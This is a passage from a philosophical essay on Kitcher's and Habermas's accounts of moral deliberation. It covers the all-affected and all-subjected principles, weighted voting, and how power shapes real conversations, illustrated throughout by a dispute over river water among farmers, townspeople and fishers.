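The participants also need a way to turn all these reactions into an overall verdict, which Kitcher calls a scheme of balancing. One person might count every reaction equally, while another might give more weight to the people with the most to lose. If the participants still cannot agree, they must finally state their schemes openly and discuss how each could count as a response to everyone's predicament. Counting equally works badly here, because twenty fishers among 650 people will be outnumbered on every question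 about the river. Giving more weight to larger losses looks better, but the participants then have to decide whether losing an orchard is worse than losing a trade, which was much of their original disagreement. Scanlon's theory starts from this kind of comparison, whereas Kitcher reaches it at the end and, like Habermas, leaves it to the participants.

Kitcher thinks the participants need only find an answer that everyone considers acceptable, even if they disagree about which answer is best. He thinks people give up on this too soon. Almost no actual discussion comes near the conditions he describes, he argues, and the loving families and close communities that come nearest often do work through hard problems. The comparison is only mildly encouraging, because members of a loving family care about one another before they talk, and the growers and the fishers may not.

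### When they still disagree

Suppose nobody has records of fish numbers from the driest years. The growers think the fish can survive if the farms draw half their usual water, and the fishers think the limit is 40 percent. Each side can still grant that nobody yet knows who is right, and that if the other side is right about the fish, it has given everyone's interests proper attention. Kitcher calls this conditional mutual engagement. It separates people who make a different guess about the facts from people who don't care what happens to their neighbours. If a group of growers had ignored the fishers, their reasoning would be faulty even if they turned out to be right about the fish.

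Kitcher thinks people should tolerate disagreements of the first kind, and that groups may sometimes test their answers by living by them, in what John Stuart Mill called "experiments of living". The members of such a group must be willing, and others should assess the plan beforehand, since not every experiment is permissible.

Toleration can postpone the search for a common rule only when a practice's effects stay mostly with the people who volunteer for it. If six families want to own their orchards in common, everyone else in the valley can wait and see. Toleration works badly for a river, because if the growers try a 50 percent cap for three dry years, the fishers are part of the experiment whether they volunteered or not. The fishers might consent to a trial that ended as soon as the count of young fish fell below some number, but then everyone in the valley would need to agree on the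 number, who does the counting, and who pays if the count comes too late.

### Eleven principles

By 2021 Kitcher was calling his method democratic contractualism, and he presented it as a way to get from a complaint to a remedy. Frederic Kellogg lists its eleven principles at the end of his review *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (2022). The table paraphrases them, grouped by topic, and keeps Kitcher's numbering.

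| Topic | Principles | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a situation problematic | 1, 2, 6 | A situation is problematic at first sight if someone resents that accepted morality permits it. If it is also urgent, it should start an inquiry. People are justified in treating it as problematic if a proper inquiry would conclude that it is. |
| How to rank complaints | 4, 5 | A complaint is urgent if a fully inclusive and well-informed deliberation, sympathetic to those complaining, would endorse it as an urgent candidate. A group may investigate any set of urgent complaints, unless everyone in that deliberation ranks some complaint it left out above one it chose. |
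| What the conversation requires | 3, 7 | A proper inquiry is an ideal conversation. It represents the perspectives of all stakeholders, it considers only proposals and supporting judgements that fit the best available information, and its participants are mutually engaged. |
| What counts as a solution and as progress | 8, 9 | A proposal is a justified resolution if an ideal conversation, representing the stakeholders in both the old situation and the new one, would endorse the change. A change is progressive if it would survive an indefinitely long series of justified resolutions. |
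| What to review without waiting for complaints | 10, 11 | Societies should regularly examine the belief that certain ways of life are unsuitable for certain groups, and should look into that belief whenever someone uses it to deny a group sympathy. |

Resentment is enough to get a complaint onto the list, and the inquiry then decides whether the complaint is sound. The fishers' anger that the farms are allowed to take as much water as they like makes the situation problematic at first sight, and so would the growers' anger at a rule that halved their water. Kitcher notes that moral inquiry, like the law, lacks the resources to hear every case. He would begin with the complaints that would bring the greatest relief if they were found justified and addressed.

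The ranking rule is weaker than it looks because it prevents only choices that no representative would defend. Suppose the valley has time for one inquiry, and two complaints have made the urgent list, one about the river and one about noisy pumps at night. If every representative ranks the river higher, the valley may not investigate the pumps instead, but it may if even one representative ranks the pumps higher. The fishers might therefore wait a long time while the valley takes up a series of lesser complaints.

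The requirement to represent the stakeholders in both the old and new situations matters more. The halving rule may lead growers to drill wells, which may dry up a spring in the next valley. The people who use that spring had no stake in the old arrangement but have one in the new arrangement, so their perspective has to be represented before anyone can call the rule a justified resolution.

Principles 4, 6, 8 and 9 all depend on what an inquiry or a conversation *would* conclude. A real meeting could approve the halving rule unanimously, but the rule would not be a justified resolution if the ideal conversation would have rejected it. The wording also doesn't require a meeting, so if an engineer imposed the rule overnight and the ideal conversation would have endorsed the change, the valley's problem would have a justified resolution. Yet Kellogg reports that Kitcher insists his method is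 for real people in the real world. These positions are compatible if real people measure what they do against the ideal conversation, but they then have to judge from imperfect meetings what a perfect one would have decided.

Progress is harder still to establish, because no one will see the end of an indefinitely long series. Kitcher defines moral truth in much the same way, as what would last through further progress. This wording leaves it unclear whether a partial improvement lasts if it is later replaced. Kitcher describes an early law of retaliation under which a man who killed another man's child would lose his own child. He considers it an improvement when the penalty fell on the killer instead, though not a final answer about punishment. If later generations abolish that penalty too, the sensible reading is that part of the first change lasted, namely the idea that no child should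 die for a parent's crime. Similarly, the valley may replace the 50 percent cap many times and still keep the idea that farms should give up water in a drought.

None of the eleven principles mentions filtering, mirroring or schemes of balancing. The 2021 method keeps only the general requirement of mutual engagement. A real group can follow this more easily, but it gets less help when its members have listened carefully to each other and still want different caps.

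### How Kitcher's conversation differs from Habermas's

Suppose a farmer gives up half his water because he has spent a month among the fishers and now cares what happens to them. For Kitcher, this is how mutual engagement should work. Habermas would ask whether the farmer has found a reason that could also convince farmers who haven't spent time with the fishers. The two views differ in degree, since Habermas also expects participants to look at a rule from everyone's position and to reconsider their own needs. But he wants them to do this to find reasons everyone can share, while Kitcher also values the change in what people want.

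Habermas wants everyone to be convinced of the result, while Kitcher asks only for an outcome that everyone can tolerate. The fishers may therefore accept the halving rule for the sake of the fish, and the growers may accept it to keep peace with their neighbours. This makes a solution easier to find, but a fisher who has lost every argument for ten years may tolerate almost anything. Kitcher guards against this by requiring the other participants to try to satisfy the fisher's wishes too, so they would have to ask why he expects so little.

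Kitcher took his conditions for a good conversation from history, whereas Habermas tried to derive his from what people presuppose when they argue. Kitcher studied the abolition of slavery in the New World, the widening of opportunities for women, and the growing acceptance of same-sex love, and compared them with cases in which change was blocked. In all three he found that people had left out some of those affected, accepted unsupported assumptions without question, and made almost no effort to engage with rival perspectives. His three conditions are the reverse of these faults.

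Kitcher therefore does not need the proof that Habermas failed to complete. But the three changes support his method of improvement only if the reader already agrees that they were improvements, and someone who regretted one of them would draw different lessons. Three cases are also not many. Kitcher calls his proposal a "first crude effort", and hopes that later generations will refine it as scientists have refined their methods since the seventeenth century. That attitude is reasonable for a method but more awkward for a standard of correctness, because the people of the valley want to know this summer whether the halving rule is right.

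Perhaps for this reason, Kitcher uses the ideal conversation as a tool for finding faults in existing practice. In the case of the council hearing that let the farms draw 80 percent of the water, we can ask whether anyone presented the fishers' point of view, whether anyone checked the flow figures, and whether the growers tried to imagine a season without fish. Each "no" identifies something for the council to put right. But the tool gives us no way to compare different faults. Suppose one meeting included everybody but used a bad measurement, and another had excellent data but no fishers. We can use the ideal to identify what was wrong with each meeting, but not to decide which one to trust.

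### Do the participants ever reason with one another?

Much of this conversation consists of people noticing and adjusting to one another's wishes. Allen Buchanan, an American philosopher, objected in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical* (2012) that any serious treatment of moral reasoning is "conspicuously absent" from *The Ethical Project*. He pointed out that a huge range of norms take everybody's wishes into account, some equally and others extremely unequally. An 80 percent cap with a small relief fund for the fishers and the halving rule both do so to some degree. To choose between them, people must be able to argue that one is a better way to settle the conflict.

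Buchanan thinks the same gap weakens Kitcher's history. On Kitcher's account, members of early bands depended on one another so heavily that each adult had something like a veto, because each could threaten to stop cooperating. Rules lasted only if they took account of everyone. In a more unequal society, the strong can often silence the weak more easily than they can satisfy them, and Buchanan asks why the strong should still prefer to remedy their altruism failures. He suggests that people can reflect on their norms and reason their way to new ones. His main example is the idea of human rights, which people have whether or not they can help or threaten anybody.

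Kitcher rejected much of this in *Afterthoughts. Reply to Comments* (2012). He argued that Buchanan had read too specific a commitment into his idea of altruism, which can vary in strength, in the people it reaches and in the occasions that prompt it. But he accepted the point about reasoning. In his own restatement, the discussants "are not shown as reasoning with one another". He agreed that his account needed further conditions on when people must attempt a justification and what features it should have or lack.

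This was the right concession. Suppose the growers condemn the town for taking water at night, though they do the same, and a fisher points out that they are breaking Habermas's rule of consistency. Mirroring would not produce her argument, since the growers could feel real concern for her and still not notice the double standard.

The 2021 principles only partly repair the omission. Principle 7 requires the judgements that people offer in support of a proposal to fit the best information. But none of the eleven principles covers when participants owe one another a justification, or what makes a justification good beyond factual accuracy. If Kitcher added such standards, he could hardly present them as timeless demands of reason, since he criticises Scanlon for relying on an ahistorical notion of reasonableness. He would have to draw them from the historical record, as he did with his other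 conditions, by looking for the kinds of argument that have helped people correct their moral mistakes.

### Changing the valley as well as its people

Thomas, a philosopher at St. John's University, objects instead that Kitcher's account of how people should proceed is "far too cognitive and psychological". Kitcher takes much of his approach from the American pragmatist John Dewey, but Thomas thinks he neglects Dewey's idea that a habit is a joint product of a person's capacities and surroundings. On Dewey's view, changing how people behave therefore requires changing their surroundings too. He compared preaching goodwill while leaving institutions as they are to expecting flowers to grow in a desert.

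The growers might leave the meeting sympathetic to the fishers and still open their gates just as wide the next morning, because the gates have no marks and the only gauge is three miles downstream. Painting marks on the gates and putting a gauge on the bridge might save more fish than another evening of talk. Thomas's own examples include Vienna, where several districts have redesigned public spaces as part of an experiment in "gender mainstreaming".

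Kellogg likewise argues that shared habits resist change by discussion alone, and thinks open conflict can loosen them. He credits the prosecution of Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor convicted of homicide in 1999 for his part in a patient's death, with moving the debate about assisted dying beyond the question of suicide or homicide. But Oregon's law allowing assisted dying took effect in 1997, so the conviction cannot have started the change there, though Kevorkian's campaign did force people to pay attention.

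Thomas aimed his criticism mainly at Kitcher's essay collection *Preludes to Pragmatism* (2012), and he grants that *The Ethical Project* does better. There Kitcher says that the only way to learn what a more equal society would be like may be to create the conditions for one and see what happens. Kitcher has since called for public forums where people can bring complaints, social experiments by willing participants, and an education in which children solve increasingly hard problems in increasingly diverse groups. It is therefore no longer fair to say that he is concerned only with what goes on in people's heads. Still, the forums and the schooling are mostly ways of getting people to converse better, and Thomas also wants people to change the conditions they live in.

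His point also affects what a conversation can achieve. In the version of the water-cap example where the fishers could accept at most 40 percent and the farmers needed at least 45, no cap was acceptable to everyone. Better mirroring might persuade one side to change its limit. But if the valley installed drip irrigation and the trees could then live on 35 percent, any cap from 35 to 40 percent would be acceptable to all three groups without anyone becoming more sympathetic.

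## Who counts as affected, and how can they all be included?

The river example has so far included farmers, townspeople and fishers, but the halving rule would also affect the fruit pickers and the people in the next valley, whose spring may dry up if new wells are dug. Habermas and Kitcher both need some way to tell who belongs in the conversation. Political theorists have long worked on the related question of who should have a say in a collective decision. One popular answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests the decision affects.

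### What touches all

The idea goes back to a Roman maxim, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces it to private law. It appears in the emperor Justinian's sixth-century Code, in a rule that guardians who jointly managed a child's affairs could end the arrangement only if they all agreed. The child, who was most affected, had no part in the decision. The maxim was later used in politics, and Edward I of England quoted it in 1295 when he summoned the clergy to a parliament.

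The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, when he proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to take part in that government. According to *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024), Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he soon saw problems with it. A city resident may have a lot at stake in decisions about schools but little in decisions about zoning, so perhaps that resident should vote only on schools. A Latin American friend also told Dahl, half seriously, that his people ought to vote in United States elections because the results affected his country so much.

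The principle remains popular despite these doubts. In *Socialist Democracy and Solidarity*, Schmitt finds versions of it in the writings of several socialist theorists, in the Argentine uprisings of 2001 and 2002, and in the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011.

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, points out that the all-affected principle has no necessary connection to Habermas's discourse principle (D), though the two look much alike. The all-affected principle gives people a right to take part in deciding. (D) requires only that they could accept the norm, so a norm can pass (D) even if nobody has asked them. Conversely, if all 650 people in the valley vote and the town outvotes the fishers, everyone has had a say, but the result may be a rule that the fishers could never accept. An objection to giving everyone a vote may therefore not be an objection to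 (D).

### From the people affected to everyone

In an influential 2007 article, the political theorist Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle, followed consistently, includes practically everyone in the world. His argument begins with a problem of timing. The valley could deal with a drought by cutting the farms' water or by piping water from a lake in the next valley. Cutting the farms' water would harm the farmers but not the people at the lake, and building the pipe would do the reverse. So if only those whom the decision actually affects may take part, nobody can list the participants until the decision has been made.

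Including everyone whom any of the options would affect doesn't solve the problem, because the options depend on who is deciding. Farmers meeting alone might never propose a cap on farms, and townspeople meeting alone might never propose a limit on baths. To avoid letting an arbitrary group fix the agenda, the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. Lagerspetz explains that this gives everyone a potential interest in every decision, since any dollar or hour that people spend on one thing could have gone to something else. Goodin accepts this conclusion, writing that in principle nearly every person alive should have "a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere."

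Goodin grants that this is impractical and suggests looking for the feasible arrangement that comes closest. Lagerspetz doubts that "closest" has a clear meaning. If all of humanity can't vote on the river, it doesn't follow that the whole country should vote because it is the next largest group. The reasons against a world vote may also be reasons against a national one. On Goodin's reading, the principle doesn't set the boundaries of a democracy, although people were attracted to it because they hoped it would.

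This is a serious problem for anyone organizing a vote, but much less of one for a test of moral correctness, which can take one norm at a time. When someone proposes the halving rule, the participants ask whom it would affect. When someone else proposes the pipe, they ask again, and the people at the lake join the conversation. Nobody has to settle the full list of participants in advance. Habermas wrote (D) to cover everyone *possibly* affected, and Kitcher's ideal conversation includes "all human beings, including those who will come after us." The difficulty is practical, since nobody can hold such a conversation. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), a study of Kitcher's method, calls drawing the boundary of the affected a "tricky question" that he treats only very briefly.

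Hultin Rosenberg (2020) gives a narrower answer to Goodin in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*. He would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. The people at the lake would get a say only if the valley's council may lawfully build the pipe and can afford it. Election officials could apply this rule, but it depends too much on existing law to be a good test of correctness. If the council has no authority over private wells, the people whose spring the wells dry up would be excluded, even though a good rule for the river would have to limit those wells. The gap in the law that excludes them may be the very thing that needs correcting.

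Including people who aren't affected can also be a problem. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects a thousand people, in which a million others may vote too. The million can outvote the thousand despite having nothing at stake. Goodin thought this harmless, because people without an interest in the result would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz replies that people vote on prejudices, trivial interests and "nosy" preferences about how their neighbours should live, not at random.

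Goodin's reply fails even if the million do vote at random. If each of them tosses a fair coin, the gap between their votes for the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000, equal to the size of the affected group. They would therefore outvote the affected group about one time in six, even if that group were unanimous.

Sheer numbers matter less in a conversation, since a bad objection is no better when a thousand people share it. Nosy preferences are harder to exclude because Habermas's later wording of (U) refers to people's values as well as their interests. Someone in a distant city who thinks fishing is cruel, or that same-sex couples shouldn't marry, can therefore say that a permissive rule offends his values. The others have to persuade him that his disapproval is not a reason for everyone else to change how they live, and they may not succeed.

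### Four suitors and one bride

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known objection to the all-affected principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to the same woman. Her decision will affect their lives and those of other women who hoped to marry one of them, but nobody thinks she and the four men should vote on whom she marries.

Defenders of the principle can reply that only some interests count. Mark Warren's 2024 chapter *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* bases claims to inclusion on people's essential interests in self-development and self-determination. The woman's self-determination is plainly at stake when she chooses a husband, and a vote by her suitors would destroy it. But a rejected suitor may have built his whole future around her, and his loss may be as great as the loss of an orchard. He is rightly excluded because he has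 no claim to marry her, however large his interest, but that is already a moral judgement about marriage.

This does little harm in an election, because a constitution can settle beforehand which matters belong to individuals. Goodin (2011) defends a similar position in *Democratically Binding*. He thinks that ideally anyone could vote, but that democracy itself limits what people may vote on. A test of correctness can't rely so easily on a prior judgement. The old families upstream may say that the fishers are like the suitors, disappointed people with no claim on the water, and the conversation about the river is supposed to determine whether the families are right.

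The better reply, for a test of correctness, separates having a vote from being owed a justification. The suitors get no vote on her choice, but they can ask for a justification of the general rule that each person may refuse any offer of marriage. That rule affects them too, and they can accept it because each of them relies on the same freedom. (D) and (U) apply to norms like this one, not to each choice people make under them. Similarly, an orchard owner's decision to sell her land may put ten pickers out of work without giving them a vote on the sale. But if the law lets owners sell without notice to their workers, the pickers must be able to accept that law.

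This second reply is less useful for elections, where somebody must still decide who has the right to vote. It shows only that a person can be deeply affected and not have that right. Lagerspetz similarly thinks that a significant effect on a person's life usually gives that person a right to be heard, perhaps through consultation, a complaint or an appeal, but that only further reasons can turn this into a right to an equal vote.

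### Those who must obey

Other theorists defend the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people who must obey a government or a rule. Lagerspetz illustrates the idea with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser earlier favoured the all-affected principle, but worried that almost anyone's actions can affect almost anyone else. In *Scales of Justice* (2008) she adopted a version of the all-subjected principle that covers everyone subject to the same "governance structure", such as a state or an international body like the World Trade Organization.

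This view is attractive because one can usually tell in advance who has to obey. It also explains why people have a vote on laws that hardly affect them. A townswoman with her own well has little at stake in the halving rule, but the council acts in her name and can fine her if she breaks its laws.

However, the principle gives an odd result for the river when applied to one rule at a time. The halving rule binds only the thirty farmers, so only they would have a say in how much water they take. Its defenders would answer that the principle covers everyone under the council's authority, including the townspeople. But if the council's territory ends a mile above the river's mouth, the fishers live outside it and have no say. Neither do the people who use the spring in the next valley. A common authority for the whole river would include them all, but someone would have to set it up first,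 and upstream farmers who didn't want to hear from the fishers would have a good reason to oppose it.

Fung and Gray open with a larger example of the same problem, from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021). A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. This gives some countries a milder climate and others worse storms. People abroad are not subject to the laws of Texas and have no democratic way to stop him.

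The all-subjected principle, which includes only those who must obey a rule, is a plausible account of who may demand a vote from a government that can coerce them. It is less suited to moral norms, which bind everyone capable of following them. Babies and fish can't follow norms, but what people do can harm them greatly. A standard of correctness that included only those bound by the norms would therefore leave out those least able to protect themselves.

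### A larger say for a larger stake

Some people who belong in a decision have far more to lose than others. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. On their view, equal votes are fair only when stakes are about equal.

The river example shows how much this matters. The result below uses made-up stakes of 10 for each farmer, 1 for each townsperson and 20 for each fisher.

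| Group | People | Share of the vote, one each | Stake per person | Weighted votes | Share of the weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 30 | 5% | 10 | 300 | 23% |
| Townspeople | 600 | 92% | 1 | 600 | 46% |
| Fishers | 20 | 3% | 20 | 400 | 31% |
| Total | 650 | 100% | | 1,300 | 100% |

If each person has one vote, the town can ignore everyone else. If votes are weighted so that any two groups can outvote the third, the town has to win over either the farmers or the fishers.

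But the result depends on the stakes. If a fisher's stake is 10 instead of 20, the total falls to 1,100 and the town has a majority again, with 55 percent. The valley would have to agree on how much each person stands to lose before it could vote, and that is a large part of what its people disagree about. Lagerspetz makes this objection to weighted voting in general, arguing that it assumes people already know what the issues are, whose interests they affect and by how much, and agree on a fair way to balance those interests. Most political disputes are about these things.

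Weighted votes also have a discouraging history. Lagerspetz recalls that voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between 1 and 100 votes each, depending on the taxes they paid, and that Prussia's three-class system let the richest 13 to 20 percent of men dominate its politics. Defenders of such systems argued that people with more property had more at stake. They were protecting their own class, but their argument had the same form as the one for the modern proposal, differing in who measures the stakes and how.

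One way to avoid measuring stakes is to let people decide where to use their influence. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. If everyone in the valley has ten points for ten decisions, the farmers and fishers might put all of theirs on the river while each townsperson puts one point on it. The farmers would then have 300 points, the fishers 200 and the town 600, which is still a majority of 55 percent. The fishers would lose even after giving up their say on the other nine decisions.

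No system of weights protects a small group as well as a test that requires everyone's acceptance. With 31 percent of the votes, the fishers can still lose, whereas under (U) one fisher's well-founded objection defeats a rule. Stakes still matter under (U), as reasons that people give in the conversation. A fisher can explain that she will lose her livelihood without having twenty votes, and the others have to answer her, however few people are in her position.

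### The unborn, the young and the fish

Lagerspetz limits the all-affected principle to competent adults, partly to set aside disputes about children, animals and future generations. He treats people not yet born as a separate case because they can't choose or dismiss whoever speaks for them. Speaking for their interests may improve a decision, but he doesn't think it is a form of participation. It doesn't follow that their interests matter less, and (D) can still cover them because it refers to what people could accept.

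Fung and Gray mention a weaker kind of influence that suits these cases. A law can oblige decision-makers to review how their choices will affect certain interests, even if no one with those interests can speak. The valley might require a report on the river's expected state in fifty years before it approves any cap. The report can make people pay attention to the unborn, but it can't settle how the council should weigh their water against the trees alive today.

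Future people also raise Goodin's puzzle in another form. If the fishing families leave because the fish have gone, their grandchildren will grow up elsewhere, and other people will live at the river's mouth. So the decision about the river helps determine which future people it will affect. The valley's people can avoid this problem by asking what any later residents could accept, whoever they turn out to be. But they still have to guess what those residents will want. One advocate may say they will want a living river, another that they will want rich orchards, and both may be right about some of them.

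Young children are an easier case. A child of eight can say that brown water frightens her, and can ask a question that the adults have missed. A baby can't, but people can ask what it could accept as an adult looking back. Parents usually speak for their babies, though a grower who speaks for his infant son may present his own interests as the boy's. The son may one day disagree with what his father said for him, which is at least some check on the father's honesty.

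No such check exists for fish. The fishers will defend them energetically, but they also intend to catch them. A biologist could describe how warm, shallow water harms trout, but it makes no sense to ask what a trout would accept after hearing the farmers' side. Habermas, who tied moral standing closely to communication, wrote of a quasi-moral responsibility toward animals. Kitcher's formula of "all human beings" leaves animals out. Either philosopher can ask people to take animal suffering seriously, but the people in the conversation then judge how much it matters, and the animals' own agreement plays no part.

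### Every person or every perspective

If all 650 people in the valley spoke for five minutes each, the meeting would last more than fifty hours. Giving one minute to each of the eight billion people alive would take about 15,000 years. Kitcher admits that his ideal conversation can't take place, and that an attempt at it would be a cacophony. He instead wants groups of people with different backgrounds and ways of life to deliberate by its standards. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* describes the ideal as a conversation among all potentially affected individuals, but Kitcher's 2021 principle refers to the *perspectives* of all stakeholders. The difference is large because one speaker might represent hundreds of people.

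Including every perspective, rather than every person, saves time and also helps small groups be heard. In a meeting of everyone, townspeople outnumber fishers thirty to one, and the fishers' case may be hard to hear. If each perspective has a speaker, the fishers get as good a hearing as the town. So do future people, who would greatly outnumber the living if the valley could count them one by one.

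Somebody has to decide which perspectives there are. The obvious list of a farmer, a townsperson and a fisher misses differences within those groups. A tenant farmer may have less in common with his landlord than with the pickers, and a carer with a bedridden parent needs clean water more urgently than the rest of the town. If the organisers overlook the carer, nobody at the meeting will notice, because she is the person who could have pointed out the gap. People also discover perspectives by talking. A fisher who came to speak about her income may realise during the meeting that her main complaint is that nobody upstream has ever consulted her.

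Choosing participants by lot takes the decision away from the organisers, but it can miss small groups. Kitcher told Julia Hermann of *Justice Everywhere* that France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, whose 150 members were chosen by lot, was a good start, and that similar groups around the world should later talk to each other. A panel of thirty drawn at random from the valley's 650 people would include no fishers about 38 percent of the time. The organisers could reserve two places for fishers, but then they would again be deciding which groups deserve a place.

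No list of perspectives will be complete, so the list should stay open. Anyone in the valley should be able to read what was said at the meeting and object that her case was missing or badly put. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a "tripwire". When a decision harms someone's important interests and she had no influence over it, people have a reason to investigate, although they may find that the real fault lies elsewhere. This is less than a right to vote, and it works only for people who can find out about the decision and complain, but it keeps the organisers from having the final say on who counts as affected.

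Geography is often a poor guide to where such complaints will come from. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin asks whether democracies should still define their electorates by place. As Fung and Gray summarise his answer, neighbours used to have most of their dealings with one another, so territory was a fair proxy for interaction, but it no longer is. A river is an exception because it still flows past the same people, but the price of the valley's fruit may depend on buyers on another continent.

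### Experts, and people who are hard to sympathise with

Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, asks whether Kitcher can demand inclusion, good information and mutual engagement all at once. She raises concerns about the criteria for inclusion, the role of experts, and the tension between including everybody and requiring participants to be virtuous.

Kitcher partly answers the worry about expertise with his earlier denial that there are moral experts. The hydrologist can tell the valley how low the river will fall, but she has no special authority over who should bear the loss. This division of labour is reasonable but hard for her to keep to. If the council asks her for a "safe" level, she has to decide how much risk to the fish is acceptable, and a fisher and a farmer would decide that differently. She does better to report what is likely to happen at each level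 and let the others decide which levels count as safe.

The problem about virtue is harder. A grower who despises the fishers has an interest in the river like anyone else, but he will not try to see it from their side. If the others send him away, the conversation no longer includes everyone, but if he stays, it isn't mutually engaged. The same problem arises with people who have much better excuses, such as a fisher who lost her boat in the last drought while the farms upstream watered a second crop. She may be in no mood to imagine the growers' troubles, and a rule that admitted only people willing to sympathize would shut out the person with the strongest complaint.

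Since Kitcher asks for perspectives, he could let somebody calmer speak for her. The growers would then hear about the lost boat, but they might not hear how angry she is, which is part of what they need to understand. A better answer is to treat mutual engagement as something the participants work towards during the conversation, not as a condition of entry. This fits Kitcher's hope, reported by Hermann, that moral education will develop people's imagination. But an actual conversation may then have to begin, and perhaps end, with people who fall short of his standard.

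People can also take part in a conversation while others rule out their reasons. Schmitt describes a lawsuit that Vicki Frost, a mother in Tennessee, brought against a school board in 1983 over a set of reading textbooks. She and other Christian parents accepted that schools should teach critical thinking, but not about the Bible, which they regarded as the word of God. The political philosopher Joshua Cohen thinks dismissing such religious reasons as unreasonable denies believers their standing as equal citizens. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who also defend deliberative democracy, think citizens may reject the parents' reasons because children need to learn critical judgement.

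Kitcher's rule against dogmatic appeals to disputed premises puts him closer to Gutmann and Thompson. He could still let the parents describe what the lessons would do to their families and their faith, because these are effects on their lives, not claims to authority. But he can't accept "God forbids it" as a reason that settles the matter for everyone. Some of the parents would probably object that he had invited them to the conversation but wouldn't let them give their main reason.

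## What do power and false consciousness do to real conversations?

Kitcher drew his method from three historical changes, including the abolition of slavery. Two of the three philosophers who comment on it in his *Moral Progress* (2021) doubt that conversation did much to bring such changes about. Amia Srinivasan argues in "The Limits of Conversation" that much moral progress has been "a history of power", in which the dominant used their power against the oppressed, who eventually seized some of it. Rahel Jaeggi thinks progress comes at least partly from struggles that break out when a society is in deep crisis.

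The campaign for women's votes in the United States fits this description. Kellogg points out that nobody invited the suffragists to converse. When officials in St. Louis refused to register Virginia Minor as a voter in 1872, she took her case to the Supreme Court, where nine justices, all men, ruled against her.

Testini (2024), in *Progresso morale ed evoluzione*, reports Kitcher's concession that violent struggles for power were central to causing the changes he studied. Kitcher aims to find reforms that would let people make similar changes with less violence, and he admits that history alone can't show how far peaceful means will go. In *Naturalising Kant*, he compares such reforms to the invention of courts. Before courts existed, people who thought someone had wronged them gathered their allies and took revenge. Courts can be slow, ignorant or corrupt, but he thinks they were better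 than revenge from the start. The American abolitionist Frederick Douglass said that there is no progress without struggle, and Kitcher thinks this is true of a world with only "frontier morality". He hopes that institutions for moral inquiry could make Douglass's claim out of date.

This reply protects the standard from the historical objection, because how people came to accept a rule is a separate question from whether the rule is right. If the fishers win the halving rule by blocking the road to the cannery for a month, it may still be a rule that everyone could accept after a fair conversation. Kitcher can also use the ideal to describe what was wrong before the blockade, when nobody upstream had consulted the fishers. But the ideal gives the growers no reason to come to the meeting if they are doing well without one.

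Testini thinks Kitcher's reply leaves out the many forms of action between calm discussion and violence, including marches, boycotts, sit-ins and civil disobedience. Kitcher does mention protest, but mainly as a way to reveal that a situation may be problematic before conversation takes over. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives protest a larger role. She argues that powerful people won't listen to those below them as long as they can impose whatever they want, and that the oppressed have to show through their actions as well as their words that they are fit for the rights they claim. Kellogg's history gives an example. Opponents of women's suffrage had called women too delicate for public life, which became harder to say after women poured into the workforce during the First World War.

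Protest can also come after the moral argument is settled. Testini cites historians who think that defenders of slavery in the British Parliament relied mostly on economic necessity and admitted that the practice was morally troubling. If the historians are right, many people already knew that slavery was wrong and needed someone to make them act on it. Their failure to act would not be a fault in the standard of correctness. Still, no enslaved person sat in Parliament to dispute the claim of necessity, so the debate also failed Kitcher's test of inclusion.

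### Being in the room and being heard

Power can also affect a conversation that everyone has joined. In the 1990s the political scientist Lynn Sanders and the philosopher Iris Marion Young criticised theories of deliberation, including Habermas's, on these grounds. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, summarise their concern that women and other disadvantaged groups speak less than men, and that because their styles of speech differ, others are less likely to listen to them or to treat what they say as authoritative. Young wanted greetings, rhetoric and storytelling to count alongside argument. Sanders proposed testimony, in which people tell their own story without first having to find common ground.

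At the river meeting, the hydrologist shows a chart and speaks calmly. A fisher then describes the summer his father sold the boat, and his voice shakes. The others may well record her remarks as a reason and his as a feeling, although his story may be the only information they get about how a family lives through a bad season. Alexy's rules of argument entitle him to tell it, but they can't make anyone treat it as relevant.

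*Epistemic Injustice* (2007), by the British philosopher Miranda Fricker, distinguishes two ways this can wrong a speaker. In testimonial injustice, listeners believe someone less than they should because of a prejudice about people like her. If the growers assume that fishers exaggerate, they will discount an accurate report of dead trout. In hermeneutical injustice, a person can't make sense of her own experience, or explain it to others, because her society has no concept for it. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not say clearly why she had left, and the officials turned her down. The women who took up her case had to find a name for what had happened, and settled on "sexual harassment".

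Habermas and Kitcher can both condemn testimonial injustice. A prejudice about fishers is a false belief, and acting on it is a failure to engage with them. Missing concepts are harder to deal with, because everyone at the meeting may be listening carefully and in good faith. Wood's case suggests that people with similar experiences can benefit from talking among themselves before they talk to everybody else. A meeting of the whole valley, which looks like the most inclusive arrangement, might be a poor place for the pickers to work out what is bothering them.

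Power may distort moral theory too. In *Situating Moral Justification*, Jaggar and Tobin argue that several influential accounts of moral justification lend themselves to rationalising the claims of people with more social power. A test that depends on what people say when asked is open to this danger.

### Who speaks in a group of five

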